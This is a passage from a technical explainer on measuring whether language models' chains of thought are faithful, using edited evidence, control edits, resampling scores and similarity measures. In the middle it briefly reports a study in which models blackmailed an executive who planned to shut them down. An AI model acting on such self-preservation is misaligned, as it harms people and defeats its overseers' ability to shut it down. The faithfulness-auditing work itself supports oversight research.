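Gemma then answered the question from each version in a separate request, which instructed it to use only the passages, even if they contradicted its prior knowledge. A pair passed if Gemma gave the original answer for the original version and the substitute for the edited one. This left 683 HotpotQA pairs (73 per cent of those that had passed the software checks) and 417 MuSiQue pairs (62 per cent).

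Gemma was not one of the models under test, so its check did not select questions based on how those models behaved. But Gemma both proposed and verified the substitutes, and may have approved some that another reader would find odd. A pair could also fail because Gemma found the question too hard, which would make the remaining questions easier than the original set. Li and colleagues warn that a pair that passes can still contain clues to the old answer, such as a translation, part of a name or an unchanged fact. Instructing a reader to use only the passages doesn't remove this problem, since a reader who sees "born in Portugal" may answer "Portugal" and overlook "the Spanish novelist".

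They then applied a second filter, based on the chains each tested model wrote. They kept a pair only if each chain stated the answer supported by its version of the evidence and did not mention the other answer. This suited their study of what happens when a finished chain conflicts with the evidence, but it would distort a test of faithfulness. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the filter removed 51 of 200 pairs, and 48 of these failed only because the chain written from the edited evidence also named the original answer. Some of those chains may have openly discussed the conflict between the document and the model's memory, and an auditor would want to read them.

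### How an edit can fail

| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete replacement | "Spain" becomes "Portugal", but "the Spanish novelist" remains | A text search finds a form of the old answer, or the verifier still answers "Spain" |
| Contradiction elsewhere | Another paragraph describes his birth in a town near Madrid | Chains cite both places, and answers vary between samples |
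| Implausible substitute | "Cervantes was born in the United Nations" | Models give answers that neither version supports |
| Changed question | The context now discusses *Hamlet*, but the question still asks about *Don Quixote* | Chains report that the document doesn't mention the book |
| Obvious falsehood | "Cervantes was born in Japan" | Chains dispute the document and keep the old answer |

A text search for the old answer catches an incomplete replacement more easily than a contradiction, because a contradicting sentence may not contain the old answer. Leftover evidence can have a large effect. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes earlier research in which models given evidence both for and against their stored knowledge tended to answer from that knowledge. A researcher who overlooked the leftover evidence might conclude that the model had ignored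 the document, when part of the document supported its answer.

Longpre and colleagues found that when a substitute was implausible, the T5 model they tested sometimes kept its original answer and sometimes made one up. When they replaced a date or number with a piece of text, it gave its original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions like those in its training data. They also examined 40 answers that matched neither the original nor a substitute of the wrong type, and 65 per cent of these did not appear in the passage. Choosing a substitute of the same type doesn't always help. Both "3.2 million" and "1000 sq metres" count as numbers, but after the swap a passage about American agriculture referred to "1000 sq metres farmers", and the model answered with the number of agricultural workers instead.

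A substitute that makes sense can also break the sentence's grammar. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites research in which conflicting entities lowered F1 by about 3 to 4 points, and notes that damaged grammar can itself lower performance. It also cites evidence that models are more likely to accept a context when the text is coherent. A clumsy edit could therefore make a model seem to rely on its memory more than it does.

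An edit changes the question if it removes something the question refers to. Zhao and colleagues' method is particularly at risk because they never edit the question, and the book's title could easily be among the five most relevant entities. Yun and colleagues avoid this by leaving the subjects named in the question unchanged.

A model may still notice a false claim when the name in it is fictional. For example, a model that can recall who wrote *Don Quixote* may object when the context credits Tomas Arvelo. An obscure fact would provoke fewer objections, but the model still needs a stored answer for the edit to contradict, so the best facts are ones it can recall without certainty. When a model does object, the researcher should record the objection separately and keep the pair, since a chain of thought that contains an objection may well be faithful.

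### Adding two control edits

Even a well-made edit changes the wording of the context along with its facts, and models can be sensitive to changes that should not matter. When Zhao and colleagues added irrelevant material amounting to 10 per cent of the supporting documents in a set of science questions, Llama 3's F1 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting fell from 67.52 to 60.32. When they shuffled half of the sentences instead, it fell to 62.14. Without a control, a researcher could mistake an effect of this size for a response to the edited fact.

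The first control is an irrelevant edit, such as changing 1605 to 1621. It should resemble the relevant edit as closely as possible. If the relevant edit replaces a country in six places, the irrelevant edit should replace a different name about as often and in similar parts of the document.

The second control is a paraphrase, which changes the wording but not the facts. If a language model rewrote the context to introduce the false claim, the same model should write the paraphrase, so that both versions share its style. This control would help explain results like the fall in Gemini's score on CRiT-QA. If the score also fell after the factual paragraphs were paraphrased, the rewriting would account for at least part of the loss.

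The alternative names that Longpre and colleagues use for the same entity work as a small paraphrase, because "Simon Peter" and "Saint Peter" are equally correct. Even so, their model gave neither name in at least 15 per cent of cases. Some of these answers were probably right, since 16 of the 40 sampled were versions of the original answer that the scoring software had failed to recognise.

Automatic paraphrasing can introduce errors. In one of Longpre and colleagues' passages, the River Jordan became "The His Airness River", presumably because the software wrongly linked the name to the basketball player Michael Jordan, whose nickname is "His Airness". Li and colleagues, who paraphrased chains rather than documents, told a small model to keep every name and number, then used software to check that it had. Only 118 of 1,014 HotpotQA paraphrases passed for chains written by the largest Qwen3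 model they tested. Researchers can apply the same check to paraphrased documents and confirm that the verifier still answers "Spain" after both controls.

Each question then has four versions of its context: the original, the relevant edit, the irrelevant edit and the paraphrase. If the chains of thought change about as much after the paraphrase as after changing Spain to Portugal, the researcher can't attribute the change to the new birthplace.

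## Resampling the chains and computing the score

The researcher generates new chains from each edited context and compares them with the original chain. Zhao and colleagues do this in a method called Conditional Front-Door Prompting, named after a rule in causal inference. The method turns the comparison into a score and uses it to choose an answer.

### Choosing the original chains

Zhao and colleagues sort their *M* = 30 original chains into *N* = 5 groups with k-means clustering. K-means starts with five provisional centres and assigns each chain's vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Zhao and colleagues keep only the chain nearest each centre.

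In the *Don Quixote* example, one group might contain chains that quote the document and another might contain chains that recall Cervantes's life. The five remaining chains count equally from then on, even if one represents a group of 20 and another a group of one.

The encoder may not agree with the language model about which chains are alike, so Zhao and colleagues train it further. For each chain, the language model writes another with a similar meaning. Training pulls the vectors of these two chains together and pushes the first away from the chains for other questions, by minimising this quantity:

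loss = −log [ exp(*a* · *p* / τ) / (exp(*a* · *p* / τ) + Σ exp(*a* · *n* / τ)) ]

Here *a* is the vector of the chain, *p* is the vector of its rewritten version, each *n* is the vector of a chain for another question, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences between the dot products affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two other chains, with *a* · *n* equal to 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other. The loss is about 0.003 if *a* · *p* is 0.9 and rises to about 0.35 if *a* · *p* is 0.4.

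This trains the encoder to distinguish a chain about Cervantes from one about photosynthesis. After a relevant edit, the encoder has to distinguish a chain that ends in "Spain" from one that ends in "Portugal", but this doesn't directly train it to do so.

### Scoring the new chains

The model now generates *P* new chains from each edited context. Each new chain gets 1 if its cosine similarity to the original is at or above the threshold *s* and 0 if it is below, and the consistency score is the average:

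consistency score = (number of new chains with similarity ≥ *s*) / *P*

Suppose a researcher replaces Spain with Portugal, generates ten new chains and obtains these similarities to the original:

0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79, 0.62

At *s* = 0.8, the first eight chains match, and the consistency score is 8/10 = 0.8. The chains at 0.79 and 0.62 both score 0, although the first is only 0.01 below the threshold.

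The values 0.8 and 10 are illustrative, because Zhao and colleagues don't report values for *s* or *P*. Sampling ten new chains for each of their five edited contexts would add 50 chains per question to the original 30. The method compares every new chain with all five of the originals, so one new chain can match several originals or none.

### Counting the changed answers

The second number, the changed-answer share, is the average score of the matching chains, where a chain scores 1 if its answer changed and 0 if it didn't. If six of the eight matching chains now end in "Portugal" and two still end in "Spain", the share is 6/8 = 0.75.

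The method multiplies the two numbers, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The number of matching chains cancels out:

(8/10) × (6/8) = 6/10

The product is therefore the share of all new chains that both match the original and give a different answer. If no chain matches, the changed-answer share is undefined (0/0). Zhao and colleagues give no rule for this case, but the obvious choice is to set the product to 0.

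The table shows how the product treats five possible responses to the relevant edit, each with ten new chains.

| New chains | Consistency score | Changed-answer share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep the original wording and answer "Portugal" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eight match, of which six answer "Portugal" and two "Spain" | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| All answer "Portugal", but eight discuss the change at length and no longer match | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
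| All keep the original wording and answer "Spain" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All reject the document at length and answer "Spain", and none match | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

An edited context adds most to the score when the chains look the same but the answer changes. This is reasonable for selecting answers but less useful for auditing, because a model that silently repeats "Spain" and a model that openly rejects the document both score 0.

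The calculation excludes chains that changed a great deal, which may be the ones most worth reading. In the example, the chains at 0.79 and 0.62 could be the only two that mention a conflict between the document and what the model learned in training. A product of 0.6 is also ambiguous, since it could come from six matching chains whose answers all changed or from ten matching chains with six changed answers. An auditor should record the number of matching chains and the answers of all ten.

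The product is equally unsuited to irrelevant edits. If an edit changes 1605 to 1621, a good chain keeps both its argument and its answer, so it scores 0.

### Adding up the edited contexts

Each edited context has a weight that depends on which entities it replaces. The method multiplies each product by this weight and adds the results:

total = Σ (consistency score × changed-answer share × weight of the edited context)

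The sum covers every pairing of an original chain with an edited context. The next table shows the calculation for one original chain, using the three contexts and weights from the earlier example, in which Lope de Vega, Portugal and 1621 replace Cervantes, Spain and 1605.

| Entities replaced | Weight | Matching chains | Matching chains with a new answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1605 | 0.19 | 8 of 10 | 6 | 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.12 |
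| Cervantes, 1605 | 0.32 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cervantes, Spain | 0.48 | 7 of 10 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24 |

This chain's total is 0.36. A model that read all three contexts correctly would score at most about 0.68, because "Spain" is still the right answer when Cervantes and 1605 are replaced. It could score higher only by getting that answer wrong.

The weights add up to 1, so each original chain contributes between 0 and 1. With five original chains, the total can be as high as 5. Zhao and colleagues write this total as an estimate of a probability, but it can exceed 1 because a new chain may match more than one original.

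### The causal formula behind the score

Pr(*A* | do(*Q*)) is the probability of answer *A* if somebody set the question *Q* from outside, so that nothing else could influence both the question and the answer. Zhao and colleagues want this quantity because they think the ordinary probability of an answer mixes the effect of the question, which runs through the chain, with a hidden bias from training. An example of such a bias is a habit of linking certain phrases with certain answers.

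Researchers can't measure the bias, so they can't compute the effect separately at each level of bias and average the results. They instead use a front-door adjustment, which works through an intermediate step. *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nicotine as an example of such a step between cigarettes and lung cancer. A hidden trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, which would distort a direct comparison of smokers with non-smokers. Researchers could instead estimate how much smoking raises nicotine levels. They would then estimate how nicotine affects cancer risk among smokers and among non-smokers, average those two results, and combine the average with the first estimate.

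In Conditional Front-Door Prompting, the chain takes the place of nicotine. The word "conditional" refers to the context, which can influence both the question and the chain, and which the researcher therefore has to take into account. The adjustment also requires that the question affect the answer only through the chain, a strong assumption for a language model. With *c* for a chain and *e* for a context, the formula is:

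Pr(*A* | do(*Q*)) = Σ Pr(*c* | *Q*, *e*) × Pr(*A* | *c*, *Q*, *e*) × Pr(*e*)

For each pair of context and chain, the researcher multiplies the probability of the context, the probability that the context leads to the chain, and the probability that the chain leads to answer *A*. The researcher then adds up these products over all pairs.

Suppose the original *Don Quixote* context has a probability of 0.6 and the edited context, which says Portugal, has a probability of 0.4. In both contexts, 70 per cent of chains take the birthplace from the document and 30 per cent recall it from training. Every chain from the original context ends in "Spain", which contributes 0.6 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.6. Only the chains that rely on recall end in "Spain" in the edited context, which contributes 0.4 × (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.12. The total for "Spain" is 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for "Portugal".

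The researcher could have calculated 0.72 without looking at the chains. The answer is "Spain" in 100 per cent of cases with the original context and 30 per cent with the edited one, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The chains cancel out because the formula uses only one question. A full front-door adjustment also averages over other values of the question, as the nicotine study averages over smokers and non-smokers, and this step removes the hidden bias. Zhao and colleagues omit it because the question stays fixed, and they use the edited contexts to imitate changes to the question instead. The formula therefore reduces to the ordinary frequency of each answer, averaged over contexts.

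The scoring procedure also departs from the formula. Its weights cover only the edited contexts, so the document the user supplied has no weight. It estimates a chain's probability as the share of new chains that resemble it, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

The procedure departs furthest from the formula in how it handles answers. In the formula, Pr(*A* | *c*, *Q*, *e*) is the probability that a chain leads to one named answer. Two of the eight matching chains in the example say "Spain" and six say "Portugal", so a direct estimate would be 0.25 for "Spain" and 0.75 for "Portugal". The procedure instead records a single 0.75 for the original chain, whose answer was "Spain", because 75 per cent of the matching chains give a different answer. Zhao and colleagues also call this number the chain's sensitivity to changes in the context, which describes it much better than the formula's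 definition does.

### From a total to an answer

Zhao and colleagues choose the answer with the largest estimated effect, but their final formula has no term for a candidate answer. It sums over all the original chains to produce one number for the whole question, and they do not explain how to divide that number among the candidates. The most natural reading is that each original chain's total counts towards the answer that chain gave.

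On this reading, the method can work as intended. In Zhao and colleagues' question about an actress's middle name, the chains that wrongly answered "Jaret" had chosen Marissa Jaret Winokur instead of Kerry Marie Butler. Suppose an edit changes "Marie" to "Anne", and four of ten new chains choose Butler and answer "Anne" while six still choose Winokur. If each original chain matches only the new chains that chose the same actress, "Marie" scores 4/10 and "Jaret" scores 0. Zhao and colleagues state that "Marie" has the larger effect in their example but do not give the two values.

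The same reading can also give a wrong answer a higher score than the correct one. Suppose one of the original chains about *Don Quixote* uses the usual wording but ends in "France". The eight matching chains from the earlier example end in "Portugal" or "Spain", so all of them differ from it, and its product is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. An original chain that correctly ended in "Spain" gets only 0.6. If four originals end in "Spain", adding the products for each answer makes "Spain" win by 2.4 to 0.8, but averaging them makes "France" win by 0.8 to 0.6. A researcher reusing the method has to decide whether to add or average before running it.

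### How well the method chooses answers

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions with supporting documents: SciQ (science questions), HotpotQA, WikiHop, and the MuSiQue questions that need more than three steps. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and took the words after "answer is" as each model's answer. They compared the method with seven others, including majority voting, DeCoT, and Causal Prompting, an earlier front-door method (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives F1 averaged over the four sets.

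| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, no context | 11.55 | 24.83 | 34.84 |
| One chain with context | 22.22 | 41.95 | 53.30 |
| Majority voting | 27.52 | 50.17 | 57.77 |
| DeCoT | 29.70 | 50.71 | 59.84 |
| Causal Prompting | 29.21 | 48.89 | 59.39 |
| Conditional Front-Door Prompting | 32.95 | 53.43 | 60.74 |

Conditional Front-Door Prompting had the highest average with every model. It also led on exact match, which counts only answers identical to the reference. With Llama 3, it scored 40.62 per cent on this measure, compared with 36.31 for majority voting. Its lead over the next best F1 was 3.25 points with Llama 2 but only 0.90 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Llama 3, it beat majority voting by 7.61 points on HotpotQA but only 0.43 on WikiHop.

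The method's F1 also fell only slightly on the untidy science documents described earlier, by 0.26 points with the irrelevant material and 0.75 with the shuffled sentences. Majority voting's F1 fell by 3.25 and 1.87 points.

Zhao and colleagues report no margins of error, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On SciQ, F1 was 79.65 with 30 original chains, 76.45 with 40 and 79.79 with 50. There is no obvious reason for 40 chains to do worse than both 30 and 50, and the drop is larger than the method's 2.08-point lead over majority voting on the same questions.

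Another of their tests suggests that much of the improvement doesn't come from the consistency score. When they kept only one cluster, and so only one original chain, average F1 with Llama 3 was 50.87. If each chain's total counts towards its own answer, the method has nothing to rank when there is only one chain. Taking the most central of 30 chains would then account for almost 9 of the 11.5 points by which the full method beats one ordinary chain. They also removed other parts of the method in turn, but never the consistency score.

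Miao and colleagues ran Conditional Front-Door Prompting on newer models and found no clear advantage over majority voting. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method's average F1 was 46.93, compared with 49.44 for voting. The scores were 59.24 and 59.86 with Qwen3 8B, and 58.47 and 58.44 with GPT-4o mini. Their version may differ from the original, because they describe the method as replacing entities in the chains instead of in the documents.

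Miao and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind gain little because the model writes the chains, so they can carry the same bias the adjustment should remove. Their method instead uses sentences from the document as the intermediate step. It breaks the question into parts, highlights the sentences that make each part easiest for a model to predict, and takes a majority vote. It beat ordinary voting by 0.9 to 2.0 points on average.

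All these tests measured whether the final answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their score with labels showing which chains were faithful, so the results can't show whether a high-scoring chain describes how the model reached its answer.

### Weighting chains by cluster size

Other front-door methods don't use edited contexts. In Causal Prompting, Zhang and colleagues also generate several chains, cluster them and keep the chain nearest the centre of each cluster. They then estimate each kept chain's probability from the size of its cluster, so a chain whose cluster contains 15 of the 30 chains gets a weight of 0.5.

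A second round of generation follows. For each chain it has kept, the method retrieves worked examples in which similar faulty reasoning appears next to a corrected version. The model sees these examples and tries several times to improve the chain. Each answer then receives its own total:

total for *A* = Σ (cluster size / number of chains) × (share of second-round answers equal to *A*)

Suppose three clusters have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Spain" makes up 80, 100 and 0 per cent of their second-round answers. The total for "Spain" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7. If all the other answers are "Portugal", its total is 0.3. The totals add up to 1, and each clearly belongs to one answer. Changing the worked examples also substitutes for the average over different questions that Conditional Front-Door Prompting leaves out.

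With Llama 3, Causal Prompting solved 87.95 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 82.41 per cent for majority voting. Its F1 on HotpotQA was 78.18, compared with 75.43 for majority voting. Zhang and colleagues use the adjustment only when the leading answer's share of the vote falls below a threshold, which they also call *s*, although it is unrelated to similarity. The published results use the best threshold for each model and dataset, which favours the method. Zhao and colleagues found that Causal Prompting did slightly worse than majority voting with Llama 3.

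*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ACPS, a successor to Conditional Front-Door Prompting. For questions with documents, ACPS keeps the conditional formula but no longer edits the evidence, so the context term is the same for every answer and cannot affect the ranking. ACPS weights chains by cluster size, as Causal Prompting does, and has no similarity threshold for matching them.

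ACPS also replaces full chains with "sketches", short notes that link the main ideas with arrows. It generates nine sketches at temperatures from 0 to 2, sorts them into four clusters and produces three answers per cluster, so the final result depends on 12 answers. Li and colleagues tried training the encoder further on 4,096 mathematics problems, but the results were unstable, so they went back to a ready-made one.

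With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ACPS reached an F1 of 75.97 on HotpotQA, compared with 72.51 for Causal Prompting and 69.03 for majority voting. Removing the ranking by estimated effect lowered its F1 on MuSiQue from 67.15 to 60.71. The comparison did not include Conditional Front-Door Prompting, so it is unclear whether giving up the edited contexts helped or hurt.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, apply cluster weights to questions that invite stereotypes. One question describes a retiree and a high schooler discussing risky behaviour and asks which of them is a risk-taker. The correct response is that this can't be determined from the text. Of ten initial chains, six chose the high schooler, three declined to answer and one chose the retiree. The representative chain that chose the high schooler had a weight of 0.5, compared with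 0.4 for the one that declined, so the weights alone would still rank the stereotyped answer first. Any correction has to come from the second round, when the model is given examples of biased reasoning and its corrected form.

Cluster weights measure how common a chain is but don't measure how it changes with new evidence. If a model always recalled Cervantes's birthplace instead of using the document, "Spain" could still receive a total of 1.

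## Choosing the similarity measure, the threshold and the number of samples

The ten new chains in the *Don Quixote* example have a consistency score of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.8, but very different scores at other thresholds.

| Threshold (*s*) | Chains that match | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

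The model and the edit are the same in every row. A researcher who picked the threshold after seeing the similarities could describe the model as very consistent or hardly consistent. The numbers also depend on the encoder, because two encoders can give the same pair of chains quite different similarities. Zhao and colleagues report neither their threshold nor their encoder, so readers can't tell how strict their test was.

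### Thresholds in two resampling studies

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 0.8 for a related purpose, to find which sentences in a chain affect the final answer. They cut a chain off just before a given sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its 13th sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19.

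When a sentence is removed and the model continues from that point, it often writes another sentence that means the same thing. Those continuations show little about what would happen if the idea were missing, so Bogdan and colleagues left them out. They counted a replacement as different only if its cosine similarity to the original sentence was below 0.8. This was the median similarity between removed sentences and their replacements, so about half counted as different.

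Macar and colleagues applied the same approach to a scenario where a model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. They took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. They again used the median as the threshold, but with a different encoder. A removed idea often came back later in the chain, so they kept resampling until it stayed out. Statements about survival had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed the executive, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

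The median similarity works well as a threshold for filtering sentences but badly for a consistency score. In the *Don Quixote* example, the median of the ten similarities is 0.89, so five of the ten chains match and the score is 0.5. Almost any other set of ten would get the same score, whatever the edit had done. The threshold for a consistency score has to come from chains other than the ones being scored.

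Copying the threshold of 0.8 is no safer, because Bogdan and colleagues chose it for single sentences and one encoder. Whole chains about the same question can score above it even when they disagree, because they share a topic and most of their names. The two chains about Tsutomu Seki, for example, disagreed about the document but scored 0.916.

### What cosine similarity misses

An embedding represents the whole chain as a single vector, so changing "Spain" to "Portugal" in a chain of 100 words may change the vector only slightly. The same problem arises with other small edits that change the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about additional funding for a grant programme. Changing two words without reversing the sentence's meaning gave a similarity of 0.96. Inserting "not", so that the funding might not be available, gave a higher similarity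 of 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The software raises the alarm when the cosine similarity between the two texts is below 0.60. It missed all 56 of the meaning-changing rewrites Frias tested, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness left a similarity of 0.9608.

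A stricter threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem with this software, because it scored many harmful rewrites higher than harmless ones. Frias measured how often a randomly chosen faithful rewrite would score above a randomly chosen altered one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When the alteration changed a quantity, the figure was 16 per cent in one set of texts and 7 per cent in another. When it changed "must" to "should", the figures were 0 and 12.5 per cent. For negation, which is reputed to be the worst case, they were 43 and 44 per cent.

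A measure that responds to wording will rate a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a faithful restatement, mostly because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it can replace nearly every word. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by topic and leaves negation out, and a sentence and its negation have the same topic.

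Some encoders do better when reversals and paraphrases change about the same amount of wording. On pairs that Frias built this way, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But the best threshold depended on how much wording the two texts shared, and shifted by a median of 0.26. Across nine encoder set-ups and five thresholds taken from existing software, the typical accuracy was 52.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Frias worked alone, used small sets of short instructions and reports no results for swapped place names, so the figures don't apply directly to chains about Cervantes.

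A researcher can quickly measure how much a place name affects the similarity score by replacing "Spain" with "Portugal" in the original chain by hand and comparing the two versions. If their similarity is 0.98, they count as the same at any threshold up to 0.98.

A measure of form alone is still useful after a relevant edit, as long as the researcher checks the birthplace separately. In another experiment, on how a model assesses job applicants, Macar and colleagues replaced names and pronouns with neutral words before clustering the sentences, so that the clusters wouldn't just reflect who the applicant was. The researcher could do the same in the *Don Quixote* test by replacing every country with the word "country" before encoding the chains.

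Chains can also be too long for the encoder that measures similarity. The encoder in *Thought Anchors* takes at most 256 tokens, which is plenty for a sentence, but the chains in that study averaged 4,208 tokens. Given a whole chain of that length, the encoder would process about the first 6 per cent and cut off the rest, including the answer. Two chains with the same opening could then score close to 1 even if they reached different conclusions.

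### Testing and training the encoder

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, tested whether general-purpose encoders can recognise similar reasoning. They collected 45 reasoning traces from a system of cooperating agents, five for each of nine questions, and human annotators confirmed that the five traces for each question were similar. For each trace, an encoder then had to find the others like it. Recall@10, the share of the matching traces that appear among the ten ranked closest, was 13.3 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B-Embedding and 22.2 per cent for BGE-M3-Embedding.

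These scores are surprisingly low. If the encoder ranked the other 44 traces, choosing ten at random would find 22.7 per cent of the matches (10/44), so neither model beat chance. It is hard to see why traces about the same question would look less alike than traces about different ones. The paper doesn't describe which traces the encoders searched, and a larger pool would make the scores less surprising. The result is a reason to test an encoder before using it, but it is weak evidence that encoders can't represent reasoning.

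The usual remedy is to train the encoder further. *EAGER* trains its encoder to place traces for reworded versions of the same question close together. It then reports how well the whole system detected failures, but does not report the retrieval test again with the trained encoder. Zhao and colleagues also tested their encoder's extra training only indirectly. With Llama 3, their method's average F1 was 52.13 without this training and 53.43 with it. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, at 2.38 points, and was only 0.32 points on SciQ. F1 here measures only the answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the encoder became better at telling a changed argument from an unchanged one.

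A more direct check needs a few dozen pairs of chains with known differences. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes ways to generate such pairs automatically, including negating a statement, substituting an antonym, and swapping roles ("the tiger bites the snake" becomes "the snake bites the tiger"). For the context test, the set should also include pairs that differ only in the country named, pairs in which one chain cites the document and the other cites general knowledge, and paraphrases that keep the meaning. If the encoder gives the paraphrases lower similarity scores than the altered chains, no threshold will separate them.

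### Other ways to compare chains

**Word overlap.** The simplest alternative to an encoder is to divide the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "He was born in Spain" and "He was born in Portugal" share four words out of six, for an overlap of 0.67. "He was born in Spain" and "Cervantes came from Spain" share one out of eight, or 0.13. Like cosine similarity, but to a greater degree, overlap scores the contradictory pair higher than the compatible one. However, it takes very little compute, and anyone can see why two chains received their score.

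**Two-way entailment** counts two chains as matching if an entailment model predicts that each follows from the other. In principle, this catches the contradiction between Spain and Portugal, so it suits irrelevant edits, which should leave the content unchanged. After a relevant edit, it would reject a chain that correctly gives Portugal, because that chain contradicts the original.

Frias tried replacing cosine similarity with an entailment model. The model ranked the pairs correctly 83.1 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 53.3 per cent on a second, separately written set, which is close to guessing. The second set had only 40 texts, so the true figure could be from 36 to 71 per cent. Frias tested only one entailment model, on short instructions, and other models may do better.

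**Extracted claims.** A researcher can reduce each chain to a few fields, such as the author, the birthplace, the source given for the birthplace, and the answer, and then compare the fields to see which changed. A model can fill in the fields with one request per chain, or simple search patterns may be enough when the chains are short. The method misses anything that has no field. If no field records objections to the document, a chain with three sentences disputing it could look the same as one that never mentions it.

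A language model can judge whether the two chains make the same argument. It can cope with paraphrase and explain its decision, but it also makes mistakes. Mittal and Arike (2026) measured some of these mistakes in *C²-Faith*. They took 450 chains of mathematical reasoning in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. In the first test, the judge saw one step and those before it. In the second, it saw the whole chain and had to find the bad step.

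| Judge | Bad step detected | Good step wrongly rejected | Bad step located in the full chain | Perfect chain wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected many good steps, so it is a weaker judge than it first appears. All three judges did far worse on whole chains than on single steps, and reported an error in 40 to 55 per cent of the chains that had none. It seems better to ask a judge a narrow question, such as whether a chain cites the document as the source of the birthplace, than to ask it to assess the whole chain.

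The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70 per cent of the middle steps, the judges still gave the chains an average of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.17 when it could see which steps were missing. In the context test the judge can also see the original chain, which should help it notice a missing citation. Newer models are probably better than these 2025 ones, but a researcher can test a judge by giving it pairs of chains with a planted difference and pairs without one.

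Mittal and Arike also found that ordinary text comparison would work poorly on their altered steps. In 247 of the 450, the change affected only a number or a mathematical operator, and more than 90 per cent of the characters still matched.

| Method | What it catches | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Changes of topic or large changes in the argument | Changed names, numbers and negations | Very low |
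| Word overlap | Changes in wording | Paraphrases, and small changes with large effects | None |
| Two-way entailment | Contradictions | Arguments with the same form but different facts | Two checks per pair |
| Extracted claims | Changes in the chosen facts and their sources | Anything without a field | Up to one request per chain |
| Model as judge | Differences in meaning, if the question is narrow | Omissions, and it reports errors that aren't there | One request per pair |

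### How much the method changes the result

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) took 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt had led one of 12 models to change its answer, and used three methods to classify whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

Three methods of judging whether chains were faithful gave different results. The first searched for 38 patterns matching phrases such as "the professor suggested" and classified 74.4 per cent of the chains as faithful. The second also sent any chain that the patterns missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and the figure was 69.7 per cent. The ranking of the 12 models also changed between the second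 and third methods, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B rising from ninth to third.

In many of the disagreements, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the problem, and writes that it also arrives at B. The search patterns match the mention, so the chain is counted as faithful. Claude tended to classify such chains as unfaithful because it judged the analysis to be independent of the professor's suggestion. For hints of this kind, 883 chains passed the second method and failed the third, while only 2 did the reverse. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them.

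A chain in the *Don Quixote* test could be just as ambiguous: "The document gives Portugal. That fits what I know of his family, so the answer is Portugal." A search for the word "document" would count this as crediting the source, but a stricter judge might not. Young recommends using at least two methods and reporting the range. Cost is not a major obstacle, since Claude's judgements on all 10,276 chains cost $48.99, about half a cent each.

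### The same-context baseline and the floor

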